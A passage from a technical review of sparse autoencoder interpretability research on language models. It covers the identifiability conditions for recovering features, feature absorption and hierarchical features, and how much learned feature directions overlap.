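
Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, limit the fraction of firings that two features share, instead of the co-occurrence ratio. For every ordered pair of features, they require

(samples with both i and j) / (samples with i) ≪ 1/√m

They explain this with a graph that links any two samples that share a feature, much like the one in the clustering proof. All the samples that contain feature i are linked to one another, and the condition keeps the links between different features' groups sparse. They use this condition to prove that the dictionary is identifiable and, under further assumptions, that a simplified form of SAE training finds it.

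They also tested the condition on synthetic data with m = 256, d = 48 and k = 3, using an SAE with 2,048 latents. The threshold 1/√m was 6.25%. They counted a feature as recovered if a latent matched it with cosine similarity above 0.946. As the largest shared fraction approached 6.25%, the proportion of recovered features fell sharply. The average feature was active in 1.2% of samples, so the threshold corresponded to a co-occurrence ratio of about 5. They used only one value of m, so we can't tell whether the threshold really shrinks as 1/√m or stays near a fixed fraction or ratio.

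For m = 100,000, the threshold is about 0.3%. The two features that share 20% of their firings exceed it more than sixtyfold, but common features violate the condition even when they are independent of all others. For example, an independent feature that is active on 5% of tokens is present in 5% of every other feature's firings, which is 16 times the threshold. One such feature is enough to violate the condition, and the dense latents that Sun and colleagues traced to the activations are active on more than 10% of tokens. If there are only a few such features, researchers might be able to remove their directions before training, as Delisle and Tan did with massive activations.

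The problem would remain even if all features were equally frequent. Each feature would then be active on a fraction k/m of tokens, so under independence the condition becomes k/m ≪ 1/√m, or k ≪ √m. With 32,768 features, √m is 181, which is less than the estimated 200 active features in Gemma 2 2B. With 100,000 features, √m is 316, and 200 is still not well below that. Chen and colleagues avoid this conflict in their theory by assuming that k stays constant as m grows.

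### Dependence between neighbouring tokens

The theorems also assume that samples are independent, but consecutive tokens share a topic, language and style. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B by projecting each activation onto the space spanned by those of the preceding tokens. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. Not all of this is due to context, because activations from unrelated text would also explain some of the variance. In Gemma 2 2B, 500 random directions would explain 22% if the variance were spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions, and activations from unrelated text would explain more because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

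They also estimated how many directions the activations occupy at each position in a text, using

1 / tr(C²)

where C is the average of yyᵀ over many texts, with every y scaled to length one. This number rose steadily with position, but it stayed almost constant when they shuffled the activations within each text. Lubana and colleagues conclude that later tokens need more concepts to explain them, whereas SAEs assume the same sparsity at every position.

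However, the formula counts the directions used across all texts, not within one activation. If every activation contained a single feature, drawn evenly from r perpendicular features, the formula would give r even though k = 1. The increase could therefore mean that texts differ more from one another at later positions, not that k grows.

Individual features also seem to persist. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a latent's direction outlasts the token that activated it, and fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) splits the correlation between two positions into two parts. One part comes from the same features being active at both positions, and the paper identifies this part with persistence. The other comes from different but correlated features. However, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery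 and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for concepts often activate at scattered positions instead of staying on.

SAE training ignores the order of tokens. Lubana and colleagues show this by treating the loss as a Bayesian estimate, with the sparsity penalty as a prior on the latents. Summing the penalties over tokens is equivalent to multiplying separate priors, so the latents at different positions are independent under the prior.

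They then trained an alternative that splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a sparse part for new information. It explained 73% of the variance on short stories, almost the same as the 72% for a BatchTopK SAE, but the two represented different things. The predicted part had a similarity of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the slowly changing component of the activations, compared with at most 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adds a training term that makes some latents similar on adjacent tokens. Because this term rewards persistence, those latents can't be independent evidence that features persist.

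For recovery, dependence between tokens is easier to deal with than dependence between features within one activation. Taking one token from each of many documents gives nearly independent samples. Even with consecutive tokens, averages usually converge to the same values, but more slowly.

The problem is worst for rare features. If a feature is active on 100 tokens in the training data but stays on for 50 tokens at a time, it occurs in only about two separate passages. Many of the other features in those passages would persist too, so averaging over the 100 tokens would not remove them.

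### Recovery with almost arbitrary supports

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also proved a recovery guarantee for data with strongly dependent features. In their semirandom model, a small fraction β of the samples have random supports. An adversary sees these supports and then freely chooses the supports of all the other samples, with at most k features each. The coefficients still have independent random signs. For an incoherent dictionary, their algorithm works for k up to √d divided by powers of μ, the norm of A, m/d and log m. A smaller β requires more samples but doesn't change this limit or the accuracy.

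The adversary's samples can vastly outnumber the random ones, so averages over the data are unreliable. The algorithm uses weighted averages only to produce candidate atoms, then tests each candidate z by computing ⟨z, y⟩ for every sample y. If the coefficients are ±1 and z is a true atom, the results are close to ±1 for samples that contain its feature and close to 0 for the rest. Restricted isometry and the random signs keep the interference small for any choice of supports, so the adversary can't make a true atom fail the test.

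A false candidate fails if even a small fraction of the results lie elsewhere, and the random samples ensure that some do. For example, (a₁ + a₂)/√2 gives about ±0.71 when only one of the two features is active. The directions b₁ to b₄ from the second section are harder to reject, because they pass the test on every sample with exactly two of the four atoms. They fail only on samples with other combinations, such as three of the atoms. With enough random supports, every group of three features appears together in some samples.

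Text cannot supply such samples if one feature implies another, because no text will contain the first without the second. For other features it might, since the fraction β can be small and lists, dictionaries and badly scraped web pages mix topics. But the random samples must also include every feature about equally often. In ordinary text, three independent features that are each active once in a million tokens would occur together only once in 10¹⁸ tokens, far more than the GPT-4 SAE was trained on.

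Researchers could give a model random strings or spliced documents instead, but features that depend on coherent context might then not switch on. Adding activations from unrelated texts would create new combinations of features, but it wouldn't resolve any ambiguity, because a rival dictionary that represents each activation as sparsely as the true one can represent their sums by adding the coefficients it uses for the individual activations. Even with ideal random samples, 200 active features in Gemma 2 2B would exceed √d, which is 48, before dividing by any of the other factors.

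## What happens when one feature implies another?

When one feature implies another, the activations no longer determine the direction of the more specific feature. They can still determine when each feature is active, but only if the strengths of the two features vary enough relative to each other and the SAE can use enough latents at once. In practice, latents for general concepts are often inactive on inputs where those concepts are clearly present.

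### Why no constant bounds the co-occurrence ratio

Every golden retriever is a dog, so a feature for golden retrievers (the child) should be active only when a feature for dogs (the parent) is active too. If the parent has frequency p₁ and the child has frequency p₂, they are active together with frequency p₂, and their co-occurrence ratio is

p₂ / (p₁p₂) = 1/p₁

The child's frequency cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the parent's frequency. If "dog" is active on 0.1% of tokens, the ratio is 1,000 for every breed. If a parent is active on one token in 100,000, the ratio is 100,000. If m grows while k stays fixed, the average frequency k/m shrinks, so the ratio for a typical parent grows in proportion to m.

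The ordinary recovery principle of Peng and colleagues allows high ratios, but it doesn't cover this case either, because "dog" is always active when "golden retriever" is.

### What the data leave undetermined

Let feature 1 be the parent and feature 2 the child, with coefficients z₁ and z₂. For any number λ (unrelated to the sparsity penalty in the SAE loss), we can add λz₂a₁ to the parent's term and subtract it from the child's:

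z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The right-hand side describes the same activation with a different direction for the child. For example, take a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and λ = 0.5, so that the child's new direction is (−0.5, 1). A golden retriever with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1 gives the activation (2, 1), which also equals 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 1). A dog of another breed gives (2, 0), which is twice the parent's atom in both versions. (To give the new direction unit length, we would divide it by 1.118 and multiply the child's coefficient by the same number.)

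If λ is positive, both versions have the same features active on every input, so they are equally sparse. The data determine the plane that contains the two atoms, and inputs with other dogs can reveal the parent's atom, but nothing determines the child's direction within the plane. Sparsity would distinguish the two versions if the golden retriever feature were sometimes active without the dog feature. The activation (0, 1) would then need one active feature in the original version but two in the new one, since (0, 1) = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 1).

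Further assumptions could single out one value of λ. For example, several classical theorems require the coefficients to be independent given the support. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, then z₁ + λz₂ and z₂ are independent only when λ = 0. But the loss of a standard SAE doesn't favour independent coefficients.

The choice also affects how many features we count as active. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A corgi has two active features if the child's atom is the second vector, but needs only one if the atom is the sum.

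### Splitting and absorption

*A is for Absorption* tests SAEs on the first letters of words, where the right answer is easy to check. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the first letter from the residual stream. They then searched Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent whose encoder weights best matched the probe for each letter.

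No SAE matched the probe's accuracy. At a low L0, the latents were usually right when they were active, but they missed many words. At a high L0, they missed fewer words but were often active on the wrong ones.

Some of the misses are harmless. For example, one SAE had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L", which together still cover the letter. This is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one.

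Feature absorption is harder to notice. An SAE for layer 3, with an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on the word "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. Its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

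Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before zeroing it. The model was therefore using the first-letter information, which the SAE had moved into the latent for the word.

To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but all the main latents for the letter missed. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, with no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including those trained on Qwen2 0.5B and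 Llama 3.2 1B.

The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is only weakened. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that the model has already copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so removing latents at the original word has little effect.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

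The same paper proves that absorption lowers the loss of a ReLU SAE in a simple case. Parent and child have perpendicular atoms, and both have a coefficient of 1 whenever they are active. Let δ be the amount of absorption, from 0 to 1. The child's decoder direction is a₂ + δa₁, and the parent's latent has the value 1 − δ when the child is present. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the average sum of the two latents is

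p₁ + (1 − δ)p₂

With a parent active in 25% of samples and a child in 5%, this falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which SAE training normally prevents. With unit-length directions, the child's latent has to rise to √(1 + δ²) instead. Full absorption then lowers the sum only to about 0.27, so the incentive to absorb is weaker but still present.

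A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it can activate only a limited number of latents, and full absorption frees one of them for something else. The researchers also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 synthetic features. That SAE had an L0 of 2, while the stated frequencies imply an average of 2.14 active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE mixes correlated features when its L0 is below the true number, so this example doesn't show what would happen with a large enough L0.

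### When parent and child can both be recovered

Peng and colleagues proved a version of the recovery principle for hierarchical features. Their version assumes that features come in families of one parent and two children, and that exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. Each child must have at least a fixed chance of being the active one, and no family may always occur with another. The coefficients meet the same conditions as in the ordinary version, so every combination of strengths between 0 and 1 is possible. The learned dictionary can use as many latents per activation as there are active features, counting parents and children separately.

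For a dictionary with h latents, the theorem covers every family whose parent's frequency is at least C times T, where T is the average number of active families outside the h/3 most common ones. For each covered family, the dictionary must contain three different latents, one for the parent and one for each of the two children, each active on almost the same inputs as its feature. The theorem doesn't guarantee the children's directions, which the identity above shows are undetermined.

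The proof compares the features that activations share. All activations containing the parent share only that feature, while all those containing the first child share both the parent and that child. Because the learned subspaces must nearly match the true ones, one latent must be active whenever the parent is present, and a second must also be active whenever the first child is present. The constant C is again far too large for a realistic SAE.

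The two papers reach different conclusions partly because the proof in *A is for Absorption* gives parent and child equal coefficients, while Peng and colleagues allow the child's to be larger. Absorption corresponds to a negative λ in the identity, which adds some of the parent's atom to the child's direction and lowers the parent's coefficient to z₁ − |λ|z₂. Latents can't be negative, so |λ| can't exceed the smallest ratio z₁/z₂ in the data.

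If both coefficients are always 1, the smallest ratio of the parent's coefficient to the child's is 1. Then λ can be −1, and the parent's latent is zero whenever the child is present. If the child can be arbitrarily strong compared with the parent, the smallest ratio is zero and no negative λ fits the data exactly.

Complete absorption without error requires a constant ratio, but the ratio doesn't have to be 1. The ratio between a single word such as "short" and its first letter may well be nearly constant, especially in early layers, where the activation still depends mostly on the word itself. The ratio probably varies more for broad concepts such as "dog" and "animal". Both assumptions about strength come from the proofs, not from measurements on language models.

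Absorption can still occur when the parent's strength varies slightly or the child occasionally occurs without the parent. In a toy model from *A is for Absorption*, the parent's strength varied around 1 with a variance of 0.1. When parent and child both had a strength of 1, the parent's latent had a value of only 0.22, and when the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the latent was inactive. In another toy model, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent had a value of 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone.

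### Does the parent return in larger SAEs?

The hierarchical theorem suggests that a parent feature lost in a medium-sized SAE should return in a larger one. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with features for "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one latent for this family learns a mixture of all three, which is active for every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent is active for both animals. With three, it can represent each feature separately.

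In the paper's numerical version of this example, all coefficients are 1, so two latents already reconstruct both animals perfectly. A third latent reduces the error only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary relative to each other.

They tested the prediction on two text-embedding models, with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents and three sets of labels:

- The 200,000 most frequent English words, labelled by their first letter and their first two letters.
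- About 69,000 cities, labelled by country and continent.
- About 123,000 species, labelled at six levels from kingdom to genus.

For each label, they chose the single latent and threshold that worked best on half of the data and measured F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Larger SAEs also recovered both members of more parent–child pairs.

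The city test is the weakest evidence for joint recovery. To test continents, the embedded texts were questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because otherwise no SAE could detect continents reliably. Countries were tested with a different question, so the parent (continent) and child (country) were never tested on the same text.

Words starting with "a" show a parent feature disappearing and returning. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words that activated the best latent for "a".

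| Latents | L0 | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of the words that the "a" latent missed. Their directions also contained some of the parent "a" direction. When we used directions from the largest SAE as stand-ins for the true atoms, the "ab" latent was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. We would expect this pattern from absorption.

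However, L0 also rose from 32 to 128 between these SAEs, so either change could have brought the parent back. Peng and colleagues therefore trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents at an L0 of 128, and the parent was no longer lost. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This check didn't include an SAE with 2,048 latents, but the results suggest that the number of active latents matters more than the total.

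This may also explain why the two papers report different effects of width. In both, parents were harder to recover when L0 was low. *A is for Absorption* reports more absorption in wider SAEs, but Peng and colleagues increased L0 along with width and found better recovery.

But raising L0 does not fully solve the problem for Gemma 2 2B. The first-letter latents had their best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below the 200 or more that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for its middle layer. Above those ranges, the latents were active on too many wrong words. The embedding models represent a whole text with one vector, so results for them may not carry over to the residual stream.

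### Is the hierarchy in the activations?

SAEs designed for hierarchies provide limited evidence that the activations are hierarchical, because the designs partly impose that structure. Muchane and colleagues attached a small SAE with 16 or 64 latents to each latent of a larger one, and let the small SAE be active only when that latent was. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE and showed less absorption on the first-letter task. It also learned sensible groups of latents, such as a "marriage" latent with separate latents under it for divorce and engagement.

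The better reconstruction is weak evidence for hierarchy because the new design could use more latents per activation. Each of its 32 active parents could add a child, for a total of up to 64, compared with 32 for the standard SAE.

Matryoshka SAEs consist of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, so the smallest dictionary tends to learn general concepts. To find parent and child latents in these SAEs, researchers usually check whether the parent is active on nearly all the inputs where the child is.

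*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check can be misleading. One latent was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it passed as the parent of many specific latents. Another, for times such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to resemble the direction of the child's concept, as measured by a linear probe. Their own SAE switches a child off whenever its parent is inactive, so its parent-child pairs pass the first check whatever the activations are like.

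Families that appear in ordinary SAEs are better evidence. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. They assume that each child's direction is v + αr, where v is common to the family and r is the child's own. If n children are active together, n separate latents reconstruct them exactly, while a single latent for v leaves a squared error of α²n. The single latent is cheaper overall if the penalty per active latent is above α²n/(n − 1). (They also call this absorption, but here the children disappear into the parent.)

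This formula predicts the families in which the parent should match the SAE's decoder directions better than the children do. On groups of related nouns that Zhang and colleagues had not used to design the test, the partial correlation had the predicted sign, at −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings of the children gave a correlation as strong at either layer. The decoder directions therefore reflect real families of meaning, although this doesn't show that one feature strictly implies another.

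Peng and colleagues looked for implication more directly and found 114,762 parent–child pairs in an ordinary SAE with 131,072 latents. Examples include "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns", each the parent of the next. They counted a pair only if the parent was active at least five times as often on the child's texts as on all texts, which rules out any parent active on more than a fifth of all texts. But the parent needed to be active on only about 70% of the child's texts, so many of these pairs may be strong correlations rather than strict implications.

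## Are feature directions nearly perpendicular?

In ordinary SAEs, the decoder directions are not nearly perpendicular. On average, a direction's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour is 0.3 to 0.55, compared with less than 0.1 for random directions. But an SAE trained to keep its directions apart reconstructs activations almost as well, so these overlaps are weak evidence about the true atoms.

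### Three measures of overlap

The clustering theorems and the 2015 analysis of gradient updates require incoherence, which limits the inner product of any two atoms to μ/√d. Mutual coherence, M, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms, so M is at most μ/√d in an incoherent dictionary. Ruetz and Schnass state their condition in terms of M.

Restricted isometry concerns groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property for k active features if there is a constant δ below 1 such that

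(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most k nonzero coefficients. Novikov and White use this condition, as do *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* and the identifiability theorem of Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan. Peng and colleagues need only the lower half.

Checking every group of k atoms is infeasible, but M gives an upper limit on δ. Expanding ‖Ax‖² gives ‖x‖² plus terms of the form xᵢxⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, which add up to at most (k − 1)M‖x‖², so δ is at most (k − 1)M. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also proves this limit. It is pessimistic because the terms usually cancel. With M = 0.1 and k = 10, the limit is 0.9, while a typical group of 10 random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a δ of about 0.1.

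### How far apart can the atoms be?

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or 0.016. The largest cosine among the 8.6 billion pairs formed by 131,072 such directions is about 0.10.

A careful arrangement could reduce the largest cosine, but it could hardly reduce the typical one. The table of all inner products, AᵀA, has m ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. This is also the sum of all the squared inner products. Leaving out the diagonal, the average squared cosine between two different atoms is at least

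(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

This is the simplest of the Welch bounds, a family of limits that *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) applies to SAEs. For d = 4,096 and m = 131,072, the square root of this bound is 0.0154, so random directions are almost as far apart on average as possible. M cannot be below 0.0154 either.

The classical uniqueness condition for mutual coherence is

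k < (1 + 1/M)/2

We derived this condition earlier with μ/√d in place of M. If it holds, no other combination of k atoms gives the same activation, and anyone who already knows the dictionary can find the right combination by minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients.

The condition allows 5 active features when M is 0.10 or 0.11, but only one when M is 0.9. Even the best conceivable arrangement of 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions would allow only about 33.

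If Gemma 2 2B has 200 active features, the classical condition requires M to be below 1/399, or about 0.0025. But M is at least 0.020 for any dictionary of 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions (the Welch bound). So if the estimate of 200 is roughly right, a dictionary of that size fails the condition whatever the true directions are, and any guarantee would have to come from conditions on groups of atoms.

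### Overlap in trained SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, measured each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, then averaged over all latents. They compared four designs, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70. One of them, OrtSAE, penalizes overlapping decoder directions. The table gives their results for layer 20 of two models and the values calculated for random directions.

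| Design | Nearest neighbour, Gemma 2 2B | Nearest neighbour, Llama 3 8B | Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption rate, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.784 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.327 | 0.843 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.811 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.836 | 0.095 |
| Random directions | 0.09 | 0.07 | – | – |

M is at least as large as these averages, so the classical condition allows only one active latent for the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. For OrtSAE on Gemma 2 2B, it allows at most four, while 70 are active on average.

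The table also leaves out pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions, because their cosines are negative. A single such pair brings M close to 1. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, list these pairs among the main obstacles to applying dictionary-learning theory to SAEs. The AbsTopK activation function keeps the k values that are largest in absolute size, so latents can be negative and such pairs are no longer needed.

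Encoder weights provide indirect evidence of overlap. If the atoms were perpendicular, the best way to detect one would be to take the inner product with it. For the overlapping atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a better detector of the first is (1, −1.33), which has zero inner product with the second and a cosine of only 0.6 with the first. In SAEs for text-embedding models, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average cosine of 0.57 between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction. The cosine was lower for latents with close neighbours, as we would expect if their encoder weights tilt away from those neighbours.

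### Related concepts or mixtures?

Decoder directions might overlap because related concepts lie close together in the model itself. Suppose the atoms for "corgi" and "poodle" are each the sum of a shared "dog" vector and a vector for what distinguishes the breed. If all three vectors are mutually perpendicular and have the same length, the two atoms have a cosine of 0.5.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) assumes a structure of this kind, in which features at different levels of a hierarchy interfere little but features at the same level may overlap. Its SAE chooses one latent, subtracts its contribution, and chooses the next from what remains. Each choice explains something perpendicular to the previous one, but the dictionary as a whole can contain similar directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) think high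 coherence is probably unavoidable in language models, because their features are correlated and their internal structure is complicated. The noun families in the previous section also suggest that some of the overlap reflects meaning, since randomly regrouping the nouns did not reproduce the pattern.

The other explanation is that the SAE creates the overlap. Toy models, where researchers choose the true atoms, show that this can happen. The true features in the toy example from *A is for Absorption* were perpendicular, but when the child's latent fully absorbs an equally strong parent, its direction becomes proportional to the sum of the two feature directions, a₁ + a₂, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. An L0 that is too low also causes latents to mix features.

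Some latents in language-model SAEs look like mixtures too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Latents from a large SAE often decomposed into combinations of latents from a smaller one, and many of the combinations made sense. Korznikov and colleagues trained meta-SAEs with 16,384 latents, about four active per direction. These explained 49% of the variance among the BatchTopK directions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, but only 34% among the OrtSAE directions.

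They also rebuilt individual BatchTopK latents from OrtSAE latents, keeping cases where the result had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. They rebuilt a latent for the word "Queen" from one latent for that word and another for royal titles. They rebuilt a latent for "jaw" from latents for the word itself, for mouths, and for the token "aw".

These decompositions fit both explanations. The model may represent "jaw" as a single direction close to those of related concepts, or as several features that the BatchTopK SAE merged. The table is better evidence that the overlap depends partly on the SAE. On the same activations, nearest-neighbour similarity fell from 0.354 to 0.112 while explained variance fell by only 0.007, so decoder directions can overlap much less than they do in a BatchTopK SAE and still explain almost as much variance.

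However, this doesn't show that the true atoms are nearly perpendicular, because the penalty would push latents apart even if the atoms were close together. Absorption fell from 0.220 to 0.095 as overlap fell, which suggests that the penalty removed some real errors. But the Matryoshka SAE had even less absorption with slightly more overlap, so making directions nearly perpendicular is not the only way to avoid this error, or the best one.

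For a parent and child feature, the data may not determine the angle between their directions. As the previous section showed, replacing the child's atom a₂ with a₂ − λa₁, for any positive λ, leaves every activation unchanged and equally sparse. If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, the new atom's cosine with the parent is −λ/√(1 + λ²), which can take any value between 0 and −1.

### Angles depend on the coordinates

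Hu and colleagues raise the more general problem that a model's behaviour doesn't determine the angles between atoms. If we multiplied the model's final activations by an invertible matrix and adjusted the output weights to compensate, the angles would change but every prediction would stay the same.

This matters less for the recovery theorems, because they apply in whatever coordinates the algorithm uses. It may even help, since a researcher could first transform the activations to make the atoms more nearly perpendicular. Hu and colleagues measure angles after whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The angles between activations of unrelated entities centre well away from 90 degrees before whitening and on 90 degrees afterwards. But whitening would do this for almost any data, so the result is not evidence about the atoms.

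They then tested the classical uniqueness condition, but with quantiles instead of maximums. Their score is the largest share q for which

M_q < 1/(2k_q − 1)

where a share q of all pairs have a cosine of at most M_q, and a share q of activations have at most k_q active latents. Publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models scored 68.2% on average, and the SAEs that Hu and colleagues trained scored 99.85%.

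A score of 99.85% does not establish uniqueness, because the theorem requires the inequality to hold for every pair. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, the remaining 0.15% of pairs would include about 15 neighbours of each latent, and near-copies would be among them. The new SAEs also had an easy task, since those for Gemma 2 2B had more than 36,000 latents but only about 20,000 activations per layer to reconstruct, so each activation could have had its own latent.

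### A condition on combinations that occur

Restricted isometry covers every possible group of atoms, including groups whose atoms are never active together. Nelson and colleagues replace it with a condition on only the groups that an SAE uses.

They first prove that some condition is necessary, even if every training run finds the same dictionary. In two dimensions, take the atoms

(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5)/1.118 and (0.5, 1)/1.118

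The activation (3, 3) is the sum of the first two atoms, each multiplied by 3, and also the sum of the last two, each multiplied by 2.24. If coefficients can be negative, either pair can represent any activation in the plane, so two encoders could use the same dictionary and have the same error without ever activating the same latents.

Their impossibility theorem extends this to any k of at least 2. The proof uses a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder, another encoder is equally accurate but activates different latents on some inputs. All the dictionary's atoms lie in a single k-dimensional subspace, so it doesn't resemble a trained SAE, but the result shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable coefficients.

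The weaker condition is the approximate restricted isometry property. It concerns the set S of latents active in at least one of two independently drawn activations. The dictionary has the property at level δ if, for practically every such S, the restricted isometry inequality holds for all coefficient vectors on S. The definition uses two supports for the same reason the uniqueness argument in the first section involved 2k atoms. If δ is below 1, the inequality ensures that no nonzero combination of latents in S sums to zero.

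The condition relaxes the requirement on large groups of latents more than on pairs. The two activations can come from unrelated texts, so any two latents that are ever active can be in the same S, and their cosine must then be at most δ in absolute value. Near-copies therefore make the condition harder to meet even if they are never active together. But δ only has to be below 1, so a cosine of 0.9 no longer rules out uniqueness by itself.

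For a typical set of 2k random atoms, δ is about

2√(2k/d) + 2k/d

This stays below 1 for k up to about 0.086d, or 198 for Gemma 2 2B. With 32,768 atoms, the classical condition would allow at most 25 active features for that model, even if the atoms were arranged as well as possible. If the true directions overlap no more than random ones, an estimated 200 active features is close to the limit under the weaker standard, though far above the classical limit.

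The guarantee applies to two SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. Both must have the approximate property at some δ below 1 and a reconstruction error of at most ε on every activation. In addition:

- For each latent, there are two supports that have only that latent in common, and any two latents also occur in separate supports that don't overlap.
- For each support, the coefficients fill out a region of positive volume in k dimensions.
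- The activations are bounded, and the coefficients are the best possible ones for their support.

If ε is small enough, the two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and coefficients, up to order and sign, and the differences shrink to zero as ε does. The proof matches subspaces, much like Hillar and Sommer's proof, but allows for small errors. Nelson and colleagues later used AI to help check the argument in Lean, a proof language, and found that their original second assumption was too weak. The assumption stated above is the corrected version.

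The theorem guarantees that the SAEs agree with each other, but they could still agree on something other than the true features. Its proof also requires a very small reconstruction error ε, below about 0.0066 even in the most favourable case for activations of length one and k = 40. In the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, the typical error was about 0.4. The bound is probably stricter than necessary, because separate runs in one of their synthetic tests found almost the same dictionary with an error of about 0.03.

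### What Nelson and colleagues measured

They did not measure δ itself. They measured an average over S,

R = average of (λᵢ − 1)²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of inner products between the latents in S. If all these latents were perpendicular, every eigenvalue would be 1 and R would be zero. In general, R equals the average squared cosine between two latents in S, multiplied by one less than the number of latents. To find difficult groups, they took the 2k latents with the largest encoder outputs for each activation.

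R was 0.183 for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M (d = 768, 4,096 latents, k = 40). A random set of 80 directions would give about 0.103, and SAEs trained on synthetic data with random atoms gave about 0.10. The typical cosine overlap was 0.048 for the TopK SAE and 0.036 for random directions, so latents that respond to the same activation overlap only about a third more than random directions. This result supports the assumption of nearly perpendicular directions much better than the nearest-neighbour similarities did.

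But the theorem depends on the worst case. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, δ is about 0.75, although R is only 0.10. A pair of latents with a cosine of 0.9 would add just 0.02 to R but would raise δ to at least 0.9. So R could be 0.183 even if every group contained several near-copies.

### What does it cost to make features perpendicular?

Nelson and colleagues also used R as a training penalty. The penalty reduced R from 0.183 to 0.114 in SAEs with AbsTopK and raised the squared reconstruction error only from 0.177 to 0.179.

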